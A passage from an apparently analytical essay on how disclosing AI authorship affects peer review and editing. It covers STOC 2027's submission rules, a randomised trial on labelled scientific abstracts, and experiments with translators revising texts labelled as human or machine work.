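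Without a detector, a reviewer must judge a confidential manuscript mostly by its style, and often from the abstract alone, because many invitations include only that. Most people are poor at recognizing AI writing this way, and their false alarms can harm innocent authors. Suppose reviewers received 100 papers, 30 of them written by AI, and did only as well as the annotators in Russell and colleagues' experiment who didn't use AI for writing. They would decline about 17 of the AI papers and 35 of the human ones, so two-thirds of their refusals would fall on people who had written their own work. Frequent users of AI did far better in the same experiment, but the commitment isn't limited to them.

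Hullman and Siddiq could reply that a refusal is not a rejection, because the editor invites someone else and the paper still gets a review. That reply is fair when few reviewers sign. If each invited reviewer declines with probability *r*, an editor needs 1 / (1 − *r*) invitations on average for each acceptance, so refusals by half the reviewers would double the number, from three to six for a paper that needs three reviews. The burden would also fall unevenly, because reviewers who distrust the same turns of phrase will tend to refuse the same papers. An author who used AI to smooth awkward English could be refused repeatedly without learning why.

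Scrutiny could also suffer, because reviewers who are good at noticing machine-written prose would decline such papers and leave them to colleagues who don't notice or don't mind. If the reviewers who decline are also more likely to check whether a polished proof has any substance, the weakest AI papers would get more lenient reviewers. Nobody appears to have measured this. An editor could offset it by treating a refusal as a reason to look at the paper more closely, but then the reviewer's guess about style would begin to affect the decision, which Hullman and Siddiq wanted to avoid.

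### Asking authors to explain their work

The organisers of STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference, seek the same assurance in a different way. They worry about authors who use AI to solve an open problem but do not understand the result and cannot explain it or say why it matters. The conference's 99-member programme committee voted for several new rules, which it describes as experiments.

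Each author may be named on at most five submissions, a limit meant to keep the number of papers low enough for proper discussion. Submissions are not anonymous, because the committee thinks authors should be willing to stand behind their work and because names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. The organisers post every submission publicly to discourage unfinished drafts and to let reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. These rules add to STOC's disclosure requirement and do not replace it.

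The most unusual rule is in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, which require each submission to include a recording of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and edit the recording, but a human author has to give the talk. The video may not contain new claims, correct an error or supply a missing proof. If it doesn't arrive by the deadline, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

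The limit of five papers per person has not kept the conference small. After about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, the committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. STOC lists 1,665. There might have been more without the limit, but it affects only people who would otherwise have submitted six or more papers, and ten colleagues who each write alone can still submit 50. If one committee member watched each 25-minute video, the total would be about 694 hours, or seven hours per member. With three viewers per paper, it would be 21 hours each, on top of reading the papers, which may be why watching is optional.

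Names could also weaken scrutiny in some cases. Nahar and colleagues found that people judged faulty arguments more leniently when they were labelled as written by a human, and a well-known author's name works much like a label reading "written by an expert". A famous theorist's careless proof might get an easier reading at STOC 2027 than the same proof would if it were anonymous.

A fluent talk does not show that a theorem is true. An author can understand the idea of a proof and still miss a gap on page 40, and an author who understands little of it can rehearse a script that a model wrote. Asking why a step holds would be a harder test, but reviewers can't interrupt a recording. A nervous speaker, or one with limited English, may also explain a correct result badly and have the paper rejected. STOC lets authors request exceptions to any of its rules, but they have to know in advance that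 they need one.

The committee would probably accept much of this, because it does not offer the video as a check on the proof. The paper itself must contain proofs detailed enough for a reader to verify the main claims. STOC also exists to bring researchers together, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions fails the audience even if the theorem is correct. That reason applies much less to a journal, whose readers never meet the author. A cardiology journal that copied the rule would learn whether someone on the team could describe the trial, but a reviewer would still have to check the reported doses against the data.

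STOC will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, and plans to use what it learns when designing later conferences. Acceptance figures alone would not show whether the videos helped. The committee could learn more by asking some reviewers to write down their view of a paper before and after watching its video, then comparing any change with what other experts found in the proofs.

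## How source labels changed the editing of scientific abstracts

Supporters and critics of disclosure both assume that people treat a text differently once they know who wrote it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with scientific abstracts. The paper appeared at IUI 2026, a conference on intelligent user interfaces.

Hazra and colleagues took 45 published papers from leading computer science conferences and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a new abstract for each. This gave them a human draft and an AI draft for every paper. They then recruited 297 people with relevant expertise to edit three drafts each, producing 891 edited abstracts. The researchers call these people authors, but they worked as editors, revising drafts written by someone else or by GPT-4o.

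Each editor was randomly assigned to one of four groups. Two groups received human drafts and two received AI drafts. In each pair, one group was told whether a human or an AI had written the drafts and the other was not. All the labels were true, whereas the standard experiment also uses false ones. The trial can therefore show whether editors change a human draft less when they know a human wrote it, but not what they would do with GPT-4o's draft if they believed a human wrote it. About ten editors worked on each draft, and roughly half of them saw a label, so the comparison is between people who edited the same texts.

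*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the trial's data and reprints the instructions that editors received. Under these instructions, an abstract should be 150 to 200 words long and cover the motivation, methods, results and implications. Editors could still cut, reorder and rephrase, but they should not embellish the findings or add anything that the draft did not contain.

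### Payments, reviewers and keystrokes

After the editing, 159 reviewers each compared 20 edited abstracts with the originals and accepted or rejected each edited version. According to the trial's public registration, *Accepted with Revisions* (Hazra, 2025), reviewers were to decide whether the edited abstract did adequate justice to the research in the original.

Both editors and reviewers could earn bonuses. The researchers drew one of each editor's three abstracts at random, and the editor earned a bonus if at least two reviewers accepted it. Since any of the three might be drawn, editors had a reason to work on all of them. The researchers also drew one of each reviewer's 20 pairs at random to decide that reviewer's bonus.

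This arrangement is better than asking volunteers to edit for nothing. Unlike at a journal, however, the reviewers were checking whether the edited abstract was faithful to the original, so any change could lose the editor the bonus. An editor unsure about a sentence might have left it alone for that reason. All four groups had the same incentive, so it doesn't favour one label over another, though it may have reduced the total amount of editing.

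Nobody told the reviewers whether a draft came from a human or from GPT-4o, so the trial tests how editors react to source labels but not how reviewers would. Hazra and colleagues report that the source of an abstract did not affect reviewers' decisions, though this finding concerns only the text.

Evidence about reviewers who know the source is scarce. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) know of no study that has tested whether a statement of AI use alone changes a human reviewer's rating. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, they tested AI reviewers instead. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, replaced only the section on AI use, and had six AI models fill in a review form. No model gave significantly lower ratings when the authors declared AI help with writing, code or research than when they declared no AI use. All six gave lower ratings on average when the authors declared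 that AI had done everything. If human reviewers behave similarly, declaring a grammar check is unlikely to hurt a paper's rating, but AI models are a poor substitute for people in studying human attitudes.

Software recorded and timed every keystroke and cursor movement in the editing sessions. The main measure of editing was edit distance, which depends only on the draft and the finished abstract, so it can differ a lot from the number of keystrokes. For example, an editor who types a new 80-character sentence and then deletes it has made well over 100 keystrokes but added nothing to the edit distance.

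The main outcomes in Hazra's registration are the number of edits, the type of edits and the reviewers' decisions. The trial can show whether labels change how much people edit, which is one kind of scrutiny, but not whether labels change how well people find mistakes, because none of these outcomes counts errors.

### How much the editors changed

On average, editors changed unlabeled human drafts the most and AI drafts labeled as AI the least.

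| Draft | Editor knew the source | Mean edit distance, in characters | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

An abstract of 150 to 200 words has roughly 1,000 to 1,400 characters, so the typical changes amounted to about a fifth of the text. Knowing that a human wrote the draft reduced editing by 62 characters (20%), or about ten words. If the label had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4.5% of the time (p = .045), which is just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

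People edited 34 fewer characters (14%) when they knew that AI wrote the draft, but a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = .176).

Hazra and colleagues conclude, however, that editors changed AI abstracts more when they knew the source. Their own means show the opposite, a fall from 245 characters to 211. Evidence that an AI label makes editors work harder on a text would be a strong argument for labelling, but the trial does not provide it, and the difference it found is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

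Hazra and colleagues give a different account in their abstract. They write that the volume of edits converged once editors knew the source, and that perceptions of AI authorship drove much of the editing, more than objective quality did. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the means. Telling editors that a human wrote the draft produced the larger and clearer change. Without labels, editors changed AI drafts by 65 fewer characters than human ones, which Hazra and colleagues link to how readable the AI drafts seemed. If editors left sentences alone because the sentences read well, they were responding to the text, whoever they thought wrote it.

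### Comparing the effects of the two labels

The fact that one label had a significant effect and the other did not is not enough to show that editors defer to humans but treat AI text the same whether or not they know its source. Gelman (2005), a statistician, describes inferring a difference between effects from a difference in significance as a common mistake in applied research. One effect can pass the threshold and another miss it even though the difference between them is well within the range of chance. Finding out whether the labels had different effects requires testing that difference directly.

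The published figures are enough for a rough test. The label reduced editing by 62 characters for human drafts and 34 for AI drafts, a difference of 28. The test requires the standard error of each effect, which measures how much the effect would typically vary if someone repeated the trial with new participants. For human drafts, the p-value of .045 means the effect is about 2.0 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 62 / 2.0, or 31 characters. For AI drafts, the p-value of .176 means the effect is about 1.35 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 34 / 1.35, or 25 characters.

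Different people edited the human and AI drafts, so the uncertainties combine as

√(31² + 25²) ≈ 40 characters.

The difference of 28 characters is about 0.7 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were zero, one at least that large would appear nearly half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −50 to 106 characters, so the human label may have reduced editing by up to about 106 characters more than the AI label did, or up to about 50 fewer. The data do not show that the label affects the editing of human and AI text differently.

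The claim about convergence fails for the same reason. The gap between human and AI drafts was 65 characters without labels (310 − 245) and 37 with them (248 − 211). It shrank by 28 characters, the same figure as before, with the same standard error of 40. The gap may have narrowed when editors knew the source, but the trial is too small to tell.

The trial suggests that knowing the source reduced editing for both kinds of draft. The two reductions average 48 characters, with a standard error of about 20 (p ≈ .02). This is stronger evidence than for either label alone because it uses all four groups. Algorithm aversion doesn't fit the result, since it would lead editors to change more under an AI label, and they changed less, if anything. Automation bias could explain the reduced editing of AI drafts but not of human ones.

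Not knowing a draft's source may make editors uneasy. They may suspect AI or wonder about the researchers' intentions, and change more to be safe. Akpinar and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings. They told some readers whether each abstract was human-written, AI-written or AI-edited, and had others guess. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary, the informed readers rated all three kinds higher and most often preferred the AI-edited one.

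The comparison is imperfect because having to guess probably made the readers without labels more suspicious, and because readers only gave ratings, while Hazra's editors changed the text. Still, the comparison group in both experiments didn't know the source, and people who don't know the source may be more critical than usual.

### Three abstracts per editor

These calculations rely on the published p-values and understate the uncertainty if the tests treated the 891 abstracts as independent. Each editor worked on three abstracts, all under the same label. Some people edit much more heavily than others, so one heavy editor raises the group's average through all three abstracts. The trial's registration describes the treatment as not clustered, but labels were assigned by editor rather than by abstract.

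Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of abstracts per editor and ρ is the share of the variation in editing that comes from differences between editors. If each editor has three abstracts and half of the variation comes from differences between editors, the multiplier is 1 + 2 × 0.5, or 2. Standard errors grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

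| | Estimate, in characters | Standard error if abstracts are independent | Standard error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction for human drafts | 62 | 31 | 44 |
| Reduction for AI drafts | 34 | 25 | 36 |
| Difference between the reductions | 28 | 40 | 56 |
| Average of the reductions | 48 | 20 | 28 |

With ρ at 0.5, the p-value for human drafts rises from .045 to about .16, and the p-value for the average reduction rises to about .09. The actual value of ρ could be lower, but even 0.03 would raise the p-value for human drafts above the significance threshold, and people's editing habits probably differ more than that value implies.

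A few heavily edited abstracts may also have strongly influenced the averages. With about 223 abstracts in each group, a standard error of 31 characters implies that edit distances had a standard deviation of about 330 characters, around means of 248 and 310. Edit distances can't be negative, so some must have been far above the mean. Most editors probably changed less than the average, while some replaced nearly the whole abstract.

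Da Silva and colleagues dropped 22 of the 891 sessions from their reanalysis because they judged that the editors had used AI to do the editing. That is only 2.5%, but an editor who pastes in a new version from a chatbot can easily produce an edit distance of 1,000. If one group had ten more such sessions than another, and each exceeded the usual distance by 750 characters, the group's mean would be about 34 characters higher, which is as large as the whole effect of the AI label. The sessions may have been spread evenly across the groups, in which case they matter little, but it would help to see the means without them.

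The trial also did not have a good chance of finding a difference between the labels. Researchers generally want a study large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 40, the effect of the human label would have to exceed that of the AI label by about 112 characters. Detecting a difference of 28 characters as reliably would require a standard error of 10, and therefore about 16 times as many abstracts, or around 14,000.

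The researchers did not state in their public registration the smallest effect they expected to detect. They planned for 75 editors in each of the four groups and got almost exactly that number. They filed the registration on September 8, 2025, two weeks after the intervention began, so it protects less than an advance registration would against choosing outcomes after seeing some of the data. There is no sign that this happened, and the number of edits is an obvious outcome to measure. But early registration would have been most useful for a borderline result like this one, with a p-value of .045.

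### What the reviewers accepted

Less editing did not noticeably hurt the abstracts. Labeled human drafts received 20% less editing than unlabeled ones, but their acceptance rate was almost the same, at 73.6% compared with 73.0%. For AI drafts, acceptance rose from 70.6% to 77.3% as editing fell. On average across labeled and unlabeled drafts, reviewers accepted about 73% of the human drafts and 74% of the AI ones, which supports Hazra and colleagues' statement that the source made no difference to reviewers.

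The rise of 6.7 percentage points for AI drafts is the most interesting of these figures because, if real, it would mean that telling editors about AI authorship led to better abstracts. If each abstract is counted as a single decision, the standard error of the rise is about 4 points, so chance could produce a change at least that large around one time in ten. Human drafts rose by only 0.6 points, but the difference between the two rises is about one standard error, which is too little to show that the label helped AI drafts more. Having several reviewers judge each abstract makes the rates somewhat more precise than this calculation assumes, while having three abstracts per editor makes them less precise.

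Hazra and colleagues also found a significant correlation between reviewers' decisions and the number of edits, and they credit careful stylistic editing with improving the chances of labelled AI abstracts. The four group averages show no simple relationship, since the group with the least editing had the highest acceptance rate and the group with the next least, at 245 characters, had the lowest. A correlation among individual abstracts could still exist within each group. But editors chose how much to change, so those who edited more may have differed in other ways, such as skill or interest in the bonus. An editor who understands the research well might make both more changes and fewer mistakes.

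Acceptance is also limited as a measure by what the reviewers could see. A reviewer who compares two abstracts can see that an accuracy figure has disappeared or that "may improve" has become "improves". But if the original exaggerated the result, a faithful edit would repeat the exaggeration and could still pass. Acceptance in this trial means that the editor preserved the research as described, which matters, but peer reviewers decide much more than that when they judge a paper.

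### Different kinds of edits

The editors also differed in ways the averages don't show. Hazra and colleagues report that the pattern reversed among those with doctorates, and that willingness to use AI also played a role. Both results deserve caution. People with a master's degree or higher accounted for 37% of the data, which would be about 110 editors, or 27 in each group, and only some of these can have had doctorates. With so few people, two or three unusual editors could reverse the result. The researchers could not assign willingness to use AI at random, and people who like using it may also be younger, more hurried or more confident in their English, any of which could affect how they edit.

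Education does seem to matter in Da Silva and colleagues' reanalysis, which looks at the kind of editing. They used the keystroke logs to divide each session into bursts, meaning stretches of work on one part of the text. A burst ended when the editor paused for more than two seconds or moved to a different place. They obtained 3,941 bursts from 869 sessions and sorted them, with a clustering algorithm, into four families:

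- expansion, which mainly adds text
- pruning, which mainly removes it
- substitution, which replaces words or phrases
- restructuring, which reworks a sentence or more with a mixture of changes

An editor who changes "utilise" to "use" is making a substitution, while one who splits a long sentence in two and moves the main result to the front is restructuring.

Among editors with a master's degree or more, labels had opposite effects on the two kinds of draft.

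| Share of bursts | AI draft, no label | AI draft, label | Human draft, no label | Human draft, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 24.8% | 19.0% | 17.5% | 26.9% |
| Pruning | 14.6% | 17.7% | 21.8% | 18.9% |
| Restructuring | 38.1% | 22.0% | 25.1% | 36.2% |
| Substitution | 22.5% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 18.0% |

When these editors knew that AI had written a draft, they restructured less and substituted more, and they did the reverse when they knew that a human had written it. Both changes in restructuring are significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and because they go in opposite directions, they differ by 27 percentage points. That difference is several times larger than its likely standard error, unlike the difference in edit distance. Editors with less education showed no such pattern. Their only significant change was that they pruned AI drafts less when they saw the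 label, with pruning falling from 24.4% of bursts to 16.1%.

Labels may therefore change the kinds of edits experienced editors make, even if their effect on the amount of editing doesn't differ between humans and AI. Da Silva and colleagues warn that their pool of experts was rather small. Each editor also contributed several bursts to each of three abstracts, so the number of bursts makes the evidence look more extensive than it is. A new trial with a few hundred editors who hold doctorates could check the result fairly easily, because the effect is large.

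Da Silva and colleagues attribute the shift to a stigma against AI text, which makes educated editors unwilling to restructure it. But the logs record only what editors typed, not why, and other explanations also fit. An editor who thinks badly of AI prose might be expected to restructure it more, yet these editors restructured less when they saw the AI label. They may have been replacing words that people associate with chatbots one by one, to make the abstract sound more human to the reviewers. Or they may have thought that GPT-4o's abstracts were competently organised but badly worded.

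The shift to word-for-word substitution under an AI label may even have improved the editing. Da Silva and colleagues scored the abstracts on five aspects of style, such as whether it is clear who did what and whether each sentence follows from the one before. Substitution improved weak passages on all five, while restructuring helped them comparatively little. Some of this improvement would happen whatever the editor did, because a passage with an unusually low score has more room to rise than to fall. The same effect helps explain why the highest-scoring passages tended to get worse. But if substitution is the more effective way to repair an abstract, an editor who switches to it under an AI label is not working less seriously.

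Edit distance also depends on the kind of editing. The most common kind of restructuring in the logs involved about 107 edits per burst on average, whereas a burst in which the editor only substituted characters within a phrase involved about 16. An editor who switches from restructuring sentences to replacing phrases will therefore tend to have a lower edit distance, even if they read just as carefully. This may partly explain the smaller totals for labelled AI drafts. It can't explain the fall for human drafts, at least among the more educated editors, who restructured those drafts more when they knew the source.

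Editors altered hundreds of characters per abstract, but the style scores hardly changed. AI drafts began with clearer statements of who did what and simpler sentence structure than human drafts, but their sentences followed on from one another less well. All three differences remained after editing. Of the five aspects of style scored, only two changed significantly, and only in the AI drafts, which became slightly more economical and somewhat less clear about who did what. Since editing had so little effect on style, the 62 fewer characters edited under a human label may have made little difference to readers.

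### What six editors said

Hazra and colleagues also interviewed six editors for 15 minutes each. The editors expressed doubts about both experts and language models, so neither label assured them that a text was sound. A remark from these interviews is the basis for the claim that disclosure "amplified the sense of accountability", meaning that editors who knew the source felt more responsible for the result.

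Six interviews are enough to show that some editors think this way, but too few to show how many do. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes research on when further interviews stop producing new themes. One team reached that point at the twelfth of 60 interviews with fairly similar people, another at the seventeenth, and research across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) note in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* that researchers have not agreed on a minimum. Six is low by any of these figures, particularly as the trial had four groups, with an average of one and a half interviewees each.

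If the six interviewees were a random sample of editors and each mentioned every view they held, a view that half of all editors hold would come up at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98%. For a view that one editor in ten holds, the probability would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Even if all six said that a label made them feel more accountable, the true share among editors could be as low as about 61% at the 95% confidence level. If only one said so, the reaction could be very uncommon. People who agree to an interview after a paid task may also be more conscientious than those who decline.

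The interviews can still suggest explanations worth testing, including that labels made editors feel more accountable. Editors who saw a label edited less on average, which could fit this explanation if they read the draft more closely and then changed only what needed changing. The logs record the time of every keystroke, so researchers could check whether these editors paused longer and had longer sessions. Every editor in the trial already had to satisfy reviewers to earn the bonus, so any sense of accountability from the label would have been additional. Experiments that vary how far people must answer for their work test the effect of accountability more directly than interviews can.

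Despite the professed doubts about both sources, editors who were told that a human wrote the draft changed 62 fewer characters than those told nothing. Editing also fell when the label named AI, by a smaller and less certain amount. The larger reduction under the human label looks like deference, but the difference between the two reductions could easily be chance. The results are therefore compatible with editors treating humans and AI alike, but harder to reconcile with the idea that doubt about both leads to more editing of both.

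The interviewees may have differed from most of the other editors, or described how they think they ought to work. Editors may also sincerely doubt a text and still leave it unchanged. Rewording would not settle an editor's doubt about the claim that a method is "94% accurate". The editor would need to see the results, and the instructions ruled out adding anything from outside the draft. Translators who revise a labelled draft can resolve their doubts more easily, because they can compare each doubtful sentence with the original.

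## How source labels changed the editing of translations

Translators call their work revision when a human wrote the draft translation and post-editing when a machine did. Both involve comparing the draft with the original and correcting it. Stasimioti and Sosoni describe two standards of post-editing. Full post-editing should make a text fit to publish, while light post-editing corrects its accuracy and leaves style and fluency alone. Both would correct a wrong date, but only full post-editing would replace a stiff phrase that already has the right meaning. Translators have to judge how much of this polishing a draft needs, so a source label could easily influence them.

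In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) tested the effect of source labels on 60 master's students of translation in China. The students edited two Chinese translations of the same 460-word English passage about traditional Chinese festivals. One translation was by a certified translator with about ten years' experience, and the other was by GPT-4. Another certified translator compared the two beforehand and confirmed that they were broadly similar in quality.

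Half of the students saw true labels, and the other half saw the professional's work headed "AI translation" and GPT-4's headed "human translation". This standard design put each label on each text equally often.

The session took about 90 minutes and had five steps:

1. Students edited the first translation for up to 30 minutes, without dictionaries or translation tools. They wrote each change on a sheet, with its type and their reason for it.
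2. They rated the unedited draft from 1 to 5 for fidelity, fluency and completeness.
3. After a ten-minute break, they edited the second translation, which carried the other label.
4. They rated that draft in the same way.
5. They answered a questionnaire about the task and their attitudes to AI.

The students generally believed the labels. Of those who saw swapped labels, 90% thought the professional's translation was a machine's, and 93% thought GPT-4's translation had a human style.

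### More revisions under the AI label

Students rated a draft lower and revised it more when it carried the AI label.

| | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality rating, out of 15 | 12.35 | 13.67 |
| Drafts rated 13 or higher | 41.7% | 73.3% |
| Mean number of revisions | 7.48 | 6.35 |
| Students who made 10 or more revisions | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Students who made 3 or fewer revisions | 3.3% | 11.7% |

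Cao and Zhou's table gives the mean rating under the human label as 13.67, which matches the sum of the three separate ratings. The 3.67 in their text is a misprint.

Fluency ratings fell the most under the AI label, by about 0.7 points, compared with about 0.3 each for fidelity and completeness. This is probably because students can check fidelity and completeness against the English text, whereas fluency is more a matter of taste, so expectations can influence its rating more.

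Students made 1.13 more revisions per text, or 18% more, when the text had the AI label (p = .006). Cao and Zhou don't report the test statistic or the effect size, but the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.4 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.9 revisions. The label probably increased editing, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The counts of students who edited heavily or minimally are small. With the AI label, 16 students made at least ten revisions and 2 made three or fewer, compared with 8 and 7 without it.

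Nobody judged whether the revisions improved the translations, and some of the extra changes may have damaged good sentences. Correcting a mistranslated custom and replacing a word with a synonym each count as one revision. Cao and Zhou write that the AI label made students more sensitive to errors, but they didn't plant any errors or count how many the students found.

### Attention and attitudes

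In the questionnaire, students who had seen swapped labels reported paying less attention to consistency of style than those who had seen true ones, by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less attention to cultural appropriateness, by 0.14 points. Cao and Zhou interpret this as a shift in attention under the AI label. But every student edited one text under each label and answered these questions only once, at the end, so comparing the two groups gives little evidence of what the AI label did. Cao and Zhou report no significance test for the comparison.

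Their analysis of the students' written comments has the same problem. They link words such as "errors" and "logic" to the AI label, and "style" and "culture" to the human label, but they are comparing the two groups.

Almost all students (93.3%) agreed that they check AI text more carefully. Cao and Zhou also asked whether students thought that AI quality was improving, that human translators were more reliable, that AI would replace some translators, and that editing AI text caused them more doubt. None of the five attitudes correlated significantly with the number of revisions under the AI label. Cao and Zhou conclude that the label affects people similarly, whatever their attitudes, and that changing how translators work may do more than changing their beliefs. They suggest revealing the source later or not at all.

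The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Three of the correlations were close to 0.25 and narrowly missed significance, and a sample of 60 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.35 or higher. Cao and Zhou point out that most students gave similar answers to these three questions, which also makes correlations harder to find. A more basic problem is that they compared attitudes with all the revisions a student made under the AI label, including those the student would have made anyway. To learn whose behaviour the label changed most, they would need to compare attitudes with the difference between each student's two revision counts.

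Cao and Zhou acknowledge that they studied very few texts and students from one programme. They would like to see the experiment repeated with other languages, kinds of text and levels of experience.

### Suspicion of AI or deference to humans

Every draft in the experiment had a label, so the difference of 1.13 revisions could come from suspicion of AI, deference to humans, or both. If students had made about 6.4 revisions to unlabelled drafts, nearly all of the difference would have come from the AI label, and if they had made about 7.5, nearly all of it would have come from the human label. They might also have revised unlabelled drafts more than drafts with either label, as editors did in the abstract trial, in which case both labels would have reduced editing.

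Interviews with professional translators suggest that both explanations are plausible. Teixeira (2014), in *Perceived vs. measured performance in the post-editing of suggestions from machine translation*, studied ten translators at a company in Barcelona, who were paid their usual hourly rate. They translated software manuals using suggestions, a quarter from machine translation and the rest from a translation memory, a store of earlier translations. They could see the source of each suggestion in one task but not in another.

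One translator said that if a suggestion was an exact match from the translation memory rather than machine translation, "when you go fast, you don't even look at it". Another looked at machine translation with more "respect" and had more confidence in text that a human translator had checked. Both remarks describe deference, and the second also describes extra care with machine text.

Nearly all of the translators in Teixeira's study thought they made the fewest errors when they could see the sources. Two reviewers scored the finished translations and found almost no difference, averaging 3.4 weighted errors per 100 words with the sources visible and 3.5 with them hidden. Translators can be wrong about how a label affects their work, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim by 93.3% of Cao and Zhou's students that they check AI text more carefully. However, Teixeira's comparison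 does not isolate the effect of labels, because the suggestions were already filled in when the sources were hidden, while translators had to insert them when the sources were visible.

The translators guessed at the source even when it was hidden. Some treated the unlabelled text as a colleague's finished work that only needed revising. Two thought it contained more machine translation than the other text, though the proportions were the same. An unlabelled group in Cao and Zhou's experiment would probably have made similar guesses, so it would be useful to ask the members of such a group what they believed.

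### Why the abstract trial gave a different result

Cao and Zhou found more editing under an AI label, while Hazra and colleagues found slightly less in their trial with scientific abstracts. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because Cao and Zhou compared the AI label with a human label, while Hazra and colleagues compared it with no label.

The abstract trial allows a rough version of Cao and Zhou's comparison. The human label reduced editing by 28 characters more than the AI label did. If each label would have had the same effect on the other kind of draft, editors would have changed about 28 more characters in the same draft under the AI label. The average abstract had about 250 characters of edits, so the difference is about 11%, in the same direction as Cao and Zhou's 18%. An increase of 18% would be about 45 characters, well within the trial's confidence interval of −50 to 106.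 The two experiments are compatible, but the abstract trial alone doesn't show that the labels differ.

Cao and Zhou could detect a smaller effect because each student edited under both labels. Some people revise everything heavily, and comparing each student's edits under the two labels removes much of this variation between students. If each of the 60 students had edited only one text, with 30 under each label, the standard error would have been about 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the same difference of 1.13 revisions would have had a p-value of about .12.

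A disadvantage is that students who see both labels may guess what the experiment is about and behave as they think they should. Cao and Zhou could check this with data they already have, by comparing revision counts under each label in the first round, when students had seen only one label and didn't know that another text was coming. From the paper's description, everyone seems to have started with the professional's translation, which half of them believed was AI. Giving everyone the translations in the same order makes it hard to compare the two texts, but it doesn't bias the overall comparison of labels, because each label came first for half of the students.

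The two groups of editors also had different incentives. In the abstract trial, a change that reviewers disliked could cost an editor a bonus. Cao and Zhou's students were volunteers, and the paper mentions no reward for good editing, so they probably lost only the time it took to write down a doubtful change. They were also still in training and may have treated an AI draft as an exercise in finding faults.

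The two experiments also measured editing differently, with Cao and Zhou counting revisions and Da Silva and colleagues measuring edit distance. Replacing five phrases might count as five revisions but change only 50 characters, while rewriting one sentence might count as one revision and change 100. If an AI label shifts people from rewriting to replacing, as Da Silva and colleagues found among more educated editors, it could raise the number of revisions and lower the edit distance. Neither team reports both measures, so this is only a possibility.

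### Other experiments with translators

Other experiments offer little evidence that translators edit more when they think a machine wrote the draft. Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues (2019), in *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?*, gave 47 master's students in Italy the same English translation of two university course descriptions. They told 24 students that a human had translated it and 23 that a machine had. It was actually machine translation, lightly altered so that half of its 60 sentences were correct and half needed editing.

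The researchers measured editing with HTER, which is roughly the number of words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved per 100 words.

| | Students told "human" | Students told "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Faulty sentences | 25.4 | 23.6 |

The average across both kinds of sentence was 16.3 in each group. Students who believed a machine had written the text changed slightly more of the correct sentences and slightly less of the faulty ones. That would mean they were worse at telling the two apart, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .14). The label had no significant effect on working speed either.

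This is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out one the size of Cao and Zhou's. Each student saw only one label, and each group had fewer than 30 students. By the calculation above, even groups of 30 would probably have missed an 18% difference. The instructions also asked students to keep as much of the draft as possible and not to over-edit. If labels mainly affect optional changes to style, these instructions would have hidden much of the effect. All of the students had also taken classes in machine translation and considered it useful.

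In another experiment, reported in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) told ten professional translators at an insurance company that a whole document was machine translation, although humans had translated half of the passages. Cao and Zhou cite this as an example of translators working without knowing the source, but the translators had been given false information about it. They edited the human passages almost as much as the machine ones. For German into French, they changed 28% of the human passages and 38% of the machine ones, and for German into Italian, 27% and 20%. One translator complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a passage that a human had written.

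Fischer and Läubli hid the human passages because they expected translators to judge machine text more harshly. Since everyone received the same false information, the results can't show whether that information increased editing. Fischer and Läubli suggest the reverse test, in which translators would believe that humans had written the machine text.

Joke Daems and Lieve Macken included this test in an experiment published in the book *Translation Revision and Post-editing*. They asked professional translators to revise a human translation or post-edit a machine translation, but gave some of them the other kind without telling them. Li and Daems (2025) report in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?* that the translators changed machine text the most, and improved it the most, when they thought a human had written it. Cao and Zhou's result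 would predict the opposite.

Li and Daems used the same measure of quality with 16 students in China, who had to guess the source of each draft. Two professionals classified the students' changes, with serious errors counting for two points and minor ones for one:

revision quality = (points for errors corrected − points for errors introduced) / points for all errors in the draft

Each draft contained 14 points of errors, so a student who corrected six points and introduced two would score 4/14, or 0.29. Students did better on news texts they believed were human-translated. On a human-translated news text, those who guessed correctly averaged 0.20 and those who thought it was AI averaged 0.04. On a machine-translated news text, the only student who guessed "human" scored 0.29, while those who guessed "machine" averaged 0.20. With literary machine translation, the guess made almost no difference.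 Because students made their own guesses, those who guessed "human" may also have differed in skill.

One possible reason for the professionals' behaviour is that they also infer from the label what kind of job they have. Scansani and colleagues note that speed is essential in post-editing, so a professional who sees "machine translation" may correct only the obvious errors, but polish a text labelled "human" more thoroughly. Students who have not yet worked to commercial deadlines may see the "machine translation" label mainly as a warning that the text is likely to be bad.

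## Whether an AI label helps reviewers find errors

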